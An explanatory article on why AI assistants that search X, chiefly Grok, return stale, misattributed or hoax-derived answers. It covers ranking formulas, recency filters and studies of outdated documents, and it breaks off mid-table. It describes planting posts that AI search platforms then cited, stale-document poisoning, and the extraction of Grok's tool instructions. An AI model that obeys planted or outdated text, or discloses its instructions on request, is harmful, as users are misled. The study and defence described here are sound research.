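# Why AI assistants that search live social media give stale, misattributed and invented answers

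## How an assistant answers from live social posts

Some AI assistants search social media before answering a question. A language model sends a query to the platform, receives a batch of posts and writes its reply from them, usually with links. A *retrieval-augmented assistant* is a language model that searches an outside source first and writes its answer from what it finds. Developers build these assistants because a model's *trained-in knowledge*, what it learned in training and can state without searching, stops at some date. A *live feed*, a stream of social media posts that people can search within moments of posting, can provide newer information.

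Grok is the best-documented assistant of this kind. It is built into X (formerly Twitter), where any user can summon it by tagging its account. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies inside existing threads. Users most often wanted information (36.6%) or to know whether something was true (17.8%). So a typical question is attached to somebody else's post, and often that post is what the user doubts. Claude, Cursor and other AI tools can also search X's full archive, through a server that X runs. The archive goes back to March 2006, according to X's developer documentation.

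Asking an assistant to name the company behind Grok is a useful test because the name keeps changing. The company was called xAI until July 2026, when it became SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In early October, Elon Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). The name xAI still appears in many places in the company's developer documentation.

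### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks in December 2026 what Musk's AI company is now called. xAI describes the procedure for answering as a loop. The model works out what information the question needs, then either calls a tool or answers. After a tool call, it processes the results and repeats the process until it has "sufficient information", then returns a response with citations where they apply.

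Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) formalize the same loop in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. A question *q* carries a time constraint τ, which here is "now". In round *i* the model writes a query *s*ᵢ, and the search engine *R* returns a set of timestamped documents *D*ᵢ = *R*(*s*ᵢ). After *T* rounds the model has collected *D* = *D*₁ ∪ … ∪ *D*_T, and it has to pick out the evidence that is relevant, reliable and valid at τ. The loop ends when the model, which also writes the answer, judges the evidence sufficient, or when its budget runs out.

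For the naming question, the model might search for "xAI new name" and get ten posts, most of them from July. A post that gives the October name is *answer-bearing evidence*, a retrieved post or page that contains the information needed to answer correctly. The July posts are *distractors*, retrieved texts that look relevant but point to a wrong answer. If the search returns only jokes, or two contradictory posts with no way to tell which is right, the model has *insufficient evidence*, retrieved texts that together do not settle the question. It should then search again or choose *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that it found nothing adequate. Even when the search finds the right post, the model may still answer incorrectly. Hu and colleagues trace most failures of the leading systems to what happens after retrieval.

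*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial AI search works. The system rewrites the question into search queries, retrieves candidate pages, reranks them, and has a language model write an answer with citations. Earlier research cited in the paper found that retrieval, citation and use are distinct stages, so a system can fetch a page without citing it, or cite one but take almost nothing from it.

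xAI's documentation page *Citations* distinguishes a full list of every source the model encountered from inline links within the answer. The full list includes pages that the model examined and rejected as irrelevant. Inline links are optional for the model, so switching them on does not guarantee that any appear. A link listed under an answer is therefore weak evidence that the linked post supports the answer. Grok also returned the most citations of the ten AI-search platforms that Liu and colleagues tested, at about 52 per question. The next highest platform returned about 15.

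### The X Search tool

xAI's *X Search*, a documentation page that the company last updated on 10 October 2026, sets out the tool through which Grok reads the platform. When a developer switches it on, the model can call four functions, as often as it likes and in any order.

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts that match given words and X's search operators, in Top or Latest order |
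| Semantic search | Posts close in meaning to the query, whatever their wording |
| User search | Accounts that match a name or description |
| Thread fetch | One post together with its parent posts and replies |

The choice between Top and Latest affects which posts come first, but neither order has much to do with accuracy. According to X, Latest shows the newest posts without filtering, so a two-minute-old rumour can come first. Top is a filtered search, and X ranks its results by combining the scores of three models. One of these is an engagement score, based partly on a score for the author, the popularity of attached media and whether the subject is trending. X's help page on Top results gives reposts and replies as examples of what makes a post popular. Because Top favours posts that have already attracted attention, a widely shared July announcement can outrank a less widely shared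 October correction.

The current documentation doesn't say which of the two Grok uses by default. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok for the full instructions for its search tool and published the reply (simonw, 2025). According to that reply, keyword search defaulted to Top and returned ten posts, semantic search dropped posts below a relevance score of 0.18, and user search returned three accounts. Grok may have described its tools inaccurately, and the settings may have changed since. But if the reply was accurate, an answer about what "people on X" think could start from ten popular posts.

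The model also writes its own queries, and xAI warns that results vary for this reason. Two people who ask the same thing may get answers based on different posts. The operator's standing instructions can also steer the queries. Willison quotes a line from Grok 4's instructions that told the model, on controversial questions, to search for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

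A developer can restrict the search by giving the tool a list of up to 20 accounts to include, or a list to exclude, along with a start date and an end date. These limits apply to every keyword and semantic search, whatever query the model writes, but the restriction is incomplete.

Dates work only in the form YYYY-MM-DD. The tool does not apply a date in any other format, and that includes a full date with a time of day. A developer who writes the start date as "1 December 2026" gets a search with no start date, and posts from any year can come back. Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search*, the manual for an agent that calls the same tool, describes a check that rejects malformed dates before the request goes out, which seems a sensible precaution. (The same manual warns that when the limits exclude every post, Grok may still answer from trained-in knowledge.)

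Thread fetches ignore the date and account limits. If a search limited to this week finds a reply and the model opens its thread, the parent posts can be of any age and from any account.

The tool that xAI sells to developers doesn't read images or video unless the developer turns those features on. With the default settings, the model sees a post's text but not its photograph, so it can't check a caption against the image it describes. The Grok that answers inside X may use different settings.

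Cost, like the small defaults, encourages small searches. xAI charges $5 per thousand posts fetched, and to reduce spending it recommends narrowing the accounts and dates and capping the rounds of searching. In its example, a model limited to two rounds fetched 19 posts to answer a question about a month of SpaceX posts. A cap like that can end the search before the model has gathered enough evidence.

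### How a feed differs from an archive

A search tool has much less to rely on in a social media feed than in an encyclopedia or a news archive. An encyclopedia keeps one article per subject, and its editors replace outdated information. A news archive keeps old articles, but each has a date, an author and a publisher, and often a correction at the end.

Posts are short, and many make sense only inside their thread. For example, "They've renamed it again" is useless without the post above it, but a keyword search can return it alone. Every post has a timestamp, but it records when somebody posted the words, not when the events happened. The author is harder to establish than the posting date, because many accounts are pseudonymous and a display name proves little about who is writing.

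Posts also disappear. Bobek and colleagues had to leave out exchanges in which they could no longer retrieve the question or Grok's reply, for reasons including deletion and account restrictions. When someone deletes a mistaken post, copies stay up with nothing to show that the original author withdrew it. Copies also lose their context in other ways. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, traced one video clip that people had shared with a different false caption each time: after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after Iran's missile attack on Israel in October 2024, and in a later conflict. Finding several such copies does not give an assistant independent confirmation.

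It is easy to get a false claim into the material an assistant searches. Liu and colleagues invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and wrote about it on ordinary public publishing platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI-search platforms they tested had cited their posts. The experiment covered the wider web, not X in particular, but it required only ordinary accounts, which are also available on X.

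### Three questions to ask of a wrong answer

Three questions help sort an assistant's errors: was the answer once true, is it true of someone else, and did it appear in any retrieved post? These distinctions are more useful here than "hallucination", the usual word for anything an assistant gets wrong, which is too broad.

Every statement has a *validity period*, the span of time during which it holds. "The company's name is SpaceXAI" held from July to October 2026. A *stale answer* was correct at an earlier date but is not correct at the date asked about, so its validity period began and ended before τ. "SpaceXAI" is a stale answer to a question about the company's name in December, but it is the correct answer to a question about its name in August, whenever that question is asked. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues,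 2026), a survey of errors in retrieval-augmented systems, has almost the same category under the name "outdatedness".

An *identity misattribution* is an answer that states about one person or organisation something that is true, or alleged, of another. The definition includes allegations because accusing the wrong person does damage whether or not the accusation is true. An assistant asked "What is xAI?" could make this error by reporting news about Xai, an unrelated blockchain gaming project, as news about Musk's company. The sample answer to that question in xAI's documentation distinguishes the two.

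A related error is *source misattribution*, which means crediting a claim to a source that did not make it. For example, an assistant might give the correct new company name but say that Musk announced it in a post that came from a fan account. A reader who checks only the name will miss the error.

A *fabrication* is a specific claim that is false and that no retrieved text supports, such as a company name that appears in none of the posts and that the company never used. Zhao and colleagues use a broader term, "unverifiability", for responses without adequate supporting references. These can include correct statements that a model makes from trained-in knowledge and that none of the posts mention, which are unsupported but not fabricated.

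If a retrieved post made the false claim and the assistant reported it accurately, the error is *faithful repetition*. The answer is still wrong, but comparing it with its sources won't reveal the error, because the falsehood was already in the post.

The labels can overlap, since two of the questions are about the world and one is about the model's input. If an assistant answers "xAI" in December without a supporting post, the answer is stale and, strictly, also fabricated. "Stale" is the more useful label because it identifies the cause.

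### An old video with a new caption

In 2026 a video of a large fire spread on X and other platforms with the caption "Tel Aviv now". Full Fact used a reverse image search to trace it to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, where a petroleum distribution station burned in 2022 after Houthi attacks. When Full Fact asked about the clip during a trial of several chatbots, Grok described it as a fire in Tel Aviv amid Iran's missile attacks.

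This looks like faithful repetition, because a post's caption did claim that the video showed Tel Aviv. The footage was four years old, but the claim wasn't stale, since staleness applies to statements that used to be true. The video never showed Tel Aviv, in 2022 or since. The error also isn't identity misattribution, which concerns people and organisations, although mixing up two cities is a similar mistake.

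A second fire supports that reading. In March 2026 somebody posted footage of a blaze near Glasgow Central Station with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv, and Grok again gave the caption's false location, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). This footage was new, so the age of the video did not cause the error.

In the chatbot trial, ChatGPT made a different error with the Glasgow clip, saying it matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024. This is source misattribution, because the fire happened after that date, and the precise date makes the false claim more convincing. OpenAI objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social posts, not the video files. If so, the models may have had little except captions to work from, which would help explain the errors.

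A small change in a question's wording can determine whether a wrong answer is stale or was never true. Several models in the trial mistook a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 for the march of May 2026, which was never true. If someone had asked whether the video showed the *latest* march, "yes" would have been correct until the May march and stale afterwards.

### A hoax, accurately summarised

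On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander wrestled a gun from one of them. Local news outlets named the bystander as Ahmed al Ahmed, who owned a fruit shop. According to *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union, a different name, Edward Crabtree, was already going round. It seems to have started with an article on a fake news site whose web address was registered on the day of the attack. The German broadcaster DW found numerous posts repeating the name.

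Grok also repeated the Crabtree story. According to Startup Daily, Grok described him as "a 43-year-old IT professional" and gave several users his name for about an hour. Its answers then began switching between the two men, and eventually it called the story AI-generated fake news.

The answer was never true. Its effect was identity misattribution, because it assigned al Ahmed's act to someone else. But the model had not confused two people. The age and profession in its reply match the fake article, which is good evidence that it was passing on what it had found. This is faithful repetition of a wrong name that the hoaxer supplied. In another case, people did confuse two real men, without a hoax. Another man in Sydney shared a first and last name with one of the alleged attackers, and EBU reports that people searched for the suspect on Facebook, found this man's page and spread his photograph.

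Grok made another mistake about the same attack, and the source of this one is harder to identify. Asked about the genuine video of the bystander, it said that the clip appeared to be an old one of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. A post may have said so as a joke or a smear, or the model may have invented it. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, relays a similar case, in which Grok mistook footage of a bombed school in Minab, Iran, for the aftermath of a 2021 attack in Kabul, at a time when some users were insisting that the Minab strike had never happened. Both answers are plainly wrong, but the published replies do not show whether Grok made them up or accurately repeated what a post said. Checking that requires the posts that the search returned. Developers who call the tool directly get a record of each search and a list of the sources it encountered, but someone looking at a screenshot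 of the reply has to guess.

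## Stale answers: when a post was true but no longer is

Suppose a city closes a bridge and somebody posts "Bridge closed". Nearly three days later the bridge reopens, and somebody posts that too. Two hours after the second post, a driver asks an assistant whether the bridge is open. "No" would now be a stale answer, and the assistant can arrive at it by three routes:

1. The search ranks the closure above the reopening, and the model answers from the top of the list.
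2. The reopening post exists, but the search doesn't return it.
3. The search returns both posts, and the model follows the old one.

The driver sees the same reply whether the search missed the reopening post or the model received it but didn't use it. A wider search can help only in the first case, and better instructions only in the second.

### Why similarity search can't tell two versions apart

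Semantic search uses *embeddings*. A small model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The search then compares the question's vector with each post's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

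A search that ranks posts only by their similarity to the question ignores when they were posted. "Bridge closed" and "Bridge reopened" both score well against "Is the bridge open?" because they concern the same bridge and the same kind of event. If the reopening post instead reads "traffic moving again at last", it may be less similar to the question and rank below the outdated closure post.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested whether similarity scores can distinguish contradictions from rewordings, using 98 labelled pairs of statements. The mean similarity was 0.812 when the second statement contradicted the first and 0.800 when it only reworded it. That gap is too small to mean much with a few dozen pairs, but the important result is that the scores overlap. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a tiny edit that reverses the answer, while a faithful paraphrase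 can replace nearly every word. When Yadav used similarity alone to identify the rewordings, the AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even at the best cut-off, a third of the pairs flagged as rewordings were something else.

Keyword search has its own version of the fault. A driver who asks "Is the bridge closed?" has supplied the old post's exact word.

Many systems add a *re-ranker*, a second model that reads the question alongside each candidate text and reorders the list. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, tested 19 of them on facts that had changed in Wikipedia. Each question came with one passage that gave the current fact and 50 that didn't, and every passage carried its date. Some of the 50 were outdated, and others came from the current article but lacked the answer. Of the wrong passages that the re-rankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were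 outdated. (That share depends partly on how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with.)

The wording of the question also mattered. The best re-ranker overall scored 66.3 out of 100 when questions contained phrases like "most recent", but 58.5 when they only used the present tense. People mostly ask the second kind of question, such as "Is the bridge open?"

### A score that rewards newer posts

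The obvious repair is to give newer posts a bonus. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a weighted sum of similarity and freshness, where freshness halves after a fixed time. With a half-life of 24 hours and age in hours, the formula is:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 2^(−age/24)

| Post | Similarity | Age | Freshness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
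| "Bridge closed" | 0.90 | 72 hours | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| "Bridge reopened" | 0.75 | 2 hours | 0.944 | 0.81 |
| Repost of "Bridge closed" | 0.90 | 1 hour | 0.972 | 0.92 |

On similarity alone, the closure post ranks above the reopening post, 0.90 to 0.75. The freshness bonus correctly reverses that order. Then somebody who hasn't heard about the reopening reposts the closure, and the repost scores highest of all. This happens because the formula uses the age of a post to estimate the age of the fact, and a repost is newer than the claim it repeats.

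Changing the half-life won't fix this, because the repost is both newer than the reopening and more similar to the question. Any score that rewards recency and similarity must rank it first.

The formula can also fail without a repost. The closure post's lead in similarity adds 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 points to its score, so the reopening post needs a freshness advantage of 0.35 to overcome it. A two-hour-old reopening post has that advantage only if the closure post is at least 18 hours old. If the bridge had closed eight hours ago, the closure post would score 0.87 and win. With Grofsky's default half-life of 14 days, which he chose for computer security logs, even the three-day-old closure post wins, 0.89 to 0.82. He recommends a shorter half-life for breaking news.

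*Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares this sum with multiplying similarity by freshness, which penalizes old posts more heavily. Multiplication lowers the three-day-old closure's score to 0.11, far below the reopening's 0.71. But the repost still scores 0.87, and an eight-hour-old closure still narrowly outranks the reopening.

Ranking newer pages higher does harm when the facts haven't changed. If somebody asks how long a bridge is, a ten-year-old page may be the best source. An and colleagues tested TempRALM, an existing method that adds a time score to the relevance score. It raised ranking quality on changing facts from 62.4 to 77.8 but cut it on stable facts from 60.9 to 40.3. The test on stable facts was severe because those passages carried random dates, which made the time score random too. An and colleagues got better results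 by using automated trial and error to improve the re-ranker's written instructions. Their best instructions for changing facts scored 79.2 on changing facts and lost only 1.5 points on stable facts.

### When the search misses the correction

Re-ranking only reorders what the first search returned. If the reopening post isn't in that batch, no bonus can lift it.

Grofsky saw this problem when searching descriptions of software vulnerabilities from a US government database. He measured how often the newest relevant entry appeared in the top ten results. Ranking by similarity alone never put it there. Sorting the most similar entries by date did so only 20% of the time, because the newest entry was often not among them. Applying the combined score to the whole collection raised the figure to 60%. On a second collection, of computer logon records, the same method found the newest entry every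 time with a tuned weight but never with the default weight. Grofsky calls the benefit "partial and parameter-sensitive".

*HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, shows the downside of the bonus. It is a benchmark of 96,124 questions built from changes between successive snapshots of Wikipedia. One question is which basketball team Russell Westbrook plays for. The answer was the Los Angeles Clippers in the July 2024 snapshot and the Denver Nuggets in the August one. The test's search engine held both old and new versions of the articles, 219,463 documents in all.

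When the search took no account of time, an outdated document reached the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalizing older documents cut these figures to 50% for outdated documents and 70% for current ones. The penalty therefore lost the current document for about one question in six, since a document can be old and still be current.

On a live feed, the small number of posts returned by each search makes this worse. If Grok's own account of its 2025 settings was right, a keyword search returned ten posts, with popular ones first. Three days of complaints about a closed bridge can easily fill all ten places. A second search limited to the past few hours would exclude the old complaints, as would a query using words likely to appear in a correction, such as "reopened". Either search takes little extra work, but the model won't try them unless it first infers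 that the situation may have changed.

### When the model has both versions

Ouyang and colleagues then skipped the search and gave the passages directly to the models. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The models received the current passage along with an irrelevant one in one condition and an outdated one in the other.

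| Model | Correct, with irrelevant passage | Wrong, with irrelevant passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 83% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 5% | 68% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 4% | 56% | 22% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no definite answer. A single outdated passage made wrong answers two to six times as common, even though the model's input also included the right answer and the dates.

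The order of the passages had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Llama 70B answered 90% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 75% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, answering 70% correctly, compared with 42% with the newest first. Sorting posts by date may therefore help one model and badly hurt another.

Outdated text alone was worse than no useful text. The models often gave the old answer confidently when the search found only the outdated passage, but tended to admit that they didn't know when it found neither that passage nor the current one.

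Newer models are less affected by outdated documents. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the evidence it needed and measured 70.8% accuracy. Adding outdated documents lowered that to 64.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell by about the same amount. Hu and colleagues also criticise the *HOH* benchmark because nearly all its misleading documents are older than the correct one. A model can therefore do well by always picking the newest document, without working out which claim still holds.

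Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that models rely on this shortcut. When they swapped the timestamps of the current and outdated documents but left the text alone, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A repost similarly puts a new timestamp on an old claim. The researchers' tests cover facts that change over days or weeks and exclude any that change by the minute.

### Stale-document poisoning

Most of those tests also gave the model the current text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked whether one outdated document can overturn an answer the model gets right on its own.

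They assembled 317 *knowledge reversals*, questions on which official guidance has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A typical reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each question has a current answer, a superseded answer and a short dated document supporting each. The documents came from official sources, but the model received each one as a single line giving a year and a recommendation.

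The main measure, *P*, is the poisoning rate. Let *E* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly with no document. Then:

*P* = (questions in *E* that the model gets wrong after reading the outdated document) ÷ (questions in *E*)

*P* excludes questions that the model already gets wrong, so it measures only the errors that the document causes. An unclear answer counts as wrong.

The most neutral wording presented the line as retrieved documentation from a given year, with no advice on how to use it. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30%. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. In each model, the instruction flipped 19 more answers and restored none. Outside medicine, the neutral wording overturned 29% to 44%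 of Qwen's correct answers, depending on the domain, and about 15% to 17% of Llama's.

With the "follow" instruction in place, the poisoning rates for four open models were as follows:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

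Larger models were not consistently better, and in medicine they did worse. But the table partly measures how well models follow instructions, because the instructed prompts explicitly told them to follow the document. The neutral rates are better evidence that models misjudge old text on their own. The instructed rates still matter in practice, because developers often tell an assistant to answer from its search results rather than from memory.

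Ahmed and colleagues also ran a stress test on GPT-5.5, which answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without help. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It also overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples were small. If GPT-5.5 got the same "follow" instruction as the open models, some of the 74 reversals also came from obeying that instruction.

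Current documents had the opposite effect. When given the up-to-date line and the "follow" instruction, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. They had no general difficulty using a document, but they also followed the outdated one much too often.

A model can notice that a text is old and still fail a question after reading it. In a separate exercise, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. It still failed 35 of the 53 questions that Ahmed and colleagues could compare after reading the outdated text under the "follow" instruction.

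### The same document on two dates

An outdated document and a current one make different recommendations, so comparing them can't show whether a model responds to time. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues therefore kept the old document, the question, the two answer options and the instructions the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The guidance was still in force on one date and had lapsed by the other.

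Their measure, the *applicability gap* (*G*), is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer while the document is valid, minus the share on which it gives the old answer after the document has lapsed. A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the date has a gap of 0.

Each model received the pairs in three formats: with dates only, with a sentence stating when the guidance stopped applying, and with the same information in a small table.

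| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, even the large models hardly reacted. With a stated end date they switched almost every time.

The poor results with issue dates alone probably reflect missing information as well as weak reasoning. An issue date doesn't show when guidance stopped applying. A document from 2015 may still hold in 2025 or may have lapsed in 2016. To tell which, the model needs to have learned that the guidance changed and roughly when, and then connect that to the text. If the text states that the guidance lapsed in June 2022 and the question comes from 2024, the model only has to compare the dates. Given only an issue date, a careful person who didn't know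 the guideline's history would struggle too.

Evidence from inside the models fits this account. For each large model, Ahmed and colleagues took up to 20 pairs of prompts on which it switched its answer, and copied its internal state at the question's date from one prompt into the other. This transferred most of the model's preference for one answer over the other. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect. The models also used some of the same components for ordinary date comparisons and for checking whether a number passes a threshold, so they seem to treat the task as a plain comparison. The 7B and 8B models made this comparison unreliably even when they had the end date.

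### What official guidance can't tell us about posts

This study used official guidance rather than social posts, so its poisoning rates are limited evidence about a live feed. Models may defer more to "documentation" than to a stranger's remark about a bridge, in which case posts would overturn fewer answers. None of these studies measured this. The guidance also changed over years, whereas a bridge can close and reopen in an afternoon.

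A more serious problem is that *P* counts only answers that the model gets right without searching. No model can learn from training whether a bridge is open this morning, so for breaking news the set *E* is empty and *P* is undefined. The poisoning rate applies best when posts concern something the model learned in training, as when somebody shares withdrawn medical advice and asks whether it's right. The tests that put old and new texts side by side are a closer match for live events, although they too used articles and web pages rather than posts.

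The finding about dates probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on the model already knowing the answer. A post shows when it was published but seldom includes when its information will stop being true. If a post reads only "Bridge closed", without "until 6 p.m.", the model has no end time to compare with the current time.

### Re-ranking and its measured gains

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a re-ranker against poisoning. Each question had one current and two outdated documents in the index, and the score gave equal weight to similarity and recency, plus a small bonus for wording that announces a replacement:

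score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 (if the text says that it supersedes something)

With accurate dates, this lowered poisoning, the share of correct answers that turned wrong, by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ordinary similarity search. In law, the rate fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. In medicine, it fell from 61% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o. Three of the four improvements were statistically significant, but all four were modest, since more than half of the correct answers still turned wrong.

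Without dates, results ranged from four points better to one point worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document. On a feed, a repost's timestamp accurately shows when it was posted, but it is the wrong date for the claim.

Hu and colleagues got mixed results when they re-ranked documents by both relevance and time. When the only misleading documents were outdated ones, all three models did slightly worse with re-ranking than when they read everything. When other kinds of misleading text were mixed in, re-ranking helped in some cases and hurt in others. Re-ranking is probably most useful when the model would otherwise see only the top one or two results.

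### Filters that retire old facts

Another approach is to remove the old version before the model sees it. To do that, a system needs two kinds of date for each fact: when it was true and when the system received it. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives each text a start and end date for its validity. The text's time score halves every 30 days between those dates and drops to almost nothing outside them.

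Xu tested this on a computer-generated collection of workplace policies, each with four successive versions. On 60 questions about current policy, plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first 21 times. Adding the time score alone cut that to four. Xu's full system, which also weighs how trustworthy and well connected each text is, ranked an outdated version first eight times. The confidence score caused the extra errors because it favoured authoritative texts, which were often old. The test is small, and its policies make it unusually clear which version is current.

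A person or a system still has to supply the end dates. Yadav's *supersession filter*, MemStrata, infers them from later statements. It breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as (bridge, status, closed). When a statement arrives with the same subject and relation as an earlier one but a different value, the filter ends the earlier fact's validity period and stops retrieving it, regardless of similarity.

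In four small tests on software facts, Yadav required every system to answer. Ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time, and the filter did so at most 3% of the time. Yadav's company develops MemStrata. The test statements followed tidy templates, each with one value that could change. On messier language, the step that extracts the subject, relation and value worked only about 44% of the time. Social media posts are even messier, and one like "Traffic moving again at last" leaves out both the bridge's name and its status.

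The filter has the same weakness as the recency score. In Yadav (2026), *When Old Facts Return*, the system read 130 old statements about software, then their 130 replacements, and answered 98.5% of questions correctly. When it read the old statements again, it treated them as new changes and restored the old values, and accuracy fell to 10.8%. The accuracy of a system that sorted only by recency fell to 6.9%.

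Yadav's remedy is a guard that blocks a value from returning once the filter has retired it. This restored accuracy to 97.7% on the same cases that had exposed the fault. But a retired value can become true again. If the city closes the bridge again tonight, the guard will block the new announcement as if it were a repeat of the old one, and the system will still report that the bridge is open.

Yadav proves that no cleverer rule can avoid this problem if it uses only the values and their order. The system could read "closed", "open", "closed" in two different histories. In one, the last statement is a repost and the bridge is open, while in the other, the bridge has closed again. The input is identical, so any fixed rule gives the same answer to both and is wrong about one. The system needs further evidence that an event took place, such as a new announcement from the highway authority.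 If the platform marks a post as a repost, the system can use the original's date. A retyped copy has no such mark, so the safe course is to look for more evidence or abstain.

A developer can either hide the old fact or label it as out of date. Yadav gave a 7B model either the current value alone or a sentence saying that the value was formerly A and is now B. Accuracy was 95% with the current value alone and 85% with the sentence, and stale answers rose from about 1% to 15%. Model size may explain why Ahmed and colleagues saw near-perfect switching once they stated an end date, since those models had 70 billion parameters or more and their small models did poorly. A developer with a small model should probably drop the closure post. With a large model, it may be better to keep the post and add the time the bridge reopened, so that the assistant can also answer a driver who asks whether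 the bridge was closed yesterday.

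## Reposts, hoaxes and jokes: why the newest or most repeated post can mislead

When posts disagree, an assistant could trust the newest post or the most repeated claim. Both rules often work in everyday life, but each depends on conditions that social media feeds tend not to meet.

"Trust the newest post" needs three conditions to hold:

1. The post's timestamp shows how recent its claim is. A repost breaks this condition, as when a fresh copy of "Bridge closed" outranked the news of the reopening.
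2. The post answers the question that the user asked, and not a similar one.
3. The author knows more than the authors of earlier posts did.

The third condition often fails just after an event, because people post before anyone has confirmed what happened. In July 2024, hours after a gunman shot at Donald Trump, a Grok news summary on X named the wrong man as the shooter and linked him to antifa, a far-left movement. Authorities later gave a different name, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024). Sorting posts by date does little to help this soon after an event, because even the newest posts may be guesses.

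"Trust what most posts say" works if the authors got their information separately, if they mean what they write, and if true claims attract more posts than false ones. Some arithmetic shows how much separate information matters. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a post making the claim is three times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. After *n* independent posts:

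odds that the claim is true = (1/9) × 3ⁿ

One post raises the chance that a claim is true from 10% to 25%, and three independent posts raise it to 75%. If two of the three are copies of the first, the three count as one and the chance stays at 25%, assuming people copy true and false posts equally readily.

Two posts are independent if their information has separate origins, no matter who published them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that give too much credit to medical evidence from a single trial, counts evidence as new only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants. The equivalent on a feed is a separate observation, as when two drivers each see the barrier across the bridge.

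Engagement ranking distorts the count further. A startling rumour can attract more reposts than a dull correction and rank higher in X's Top order, so the number of matching posts in a batch of ten partly reflects how striking the claim is. Money can also affect which posts people see. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) points out that X sells its blue check mark by subscription and promises to prioritise subscribers' posts.

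### How models count copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet in the sample. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies. Most of the matches they checked were news agency stories or articles shared between outlets with the same owner. Copying a post takes less effort than reprinting an article, so copies may be even more common on a social media feed.

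To test whether language models discount copies, the researchers made up 80 false claims about people who don't exist, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. The researchers presented each claim in one or more reports from invented outlets and asked the models whether it was true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
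|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

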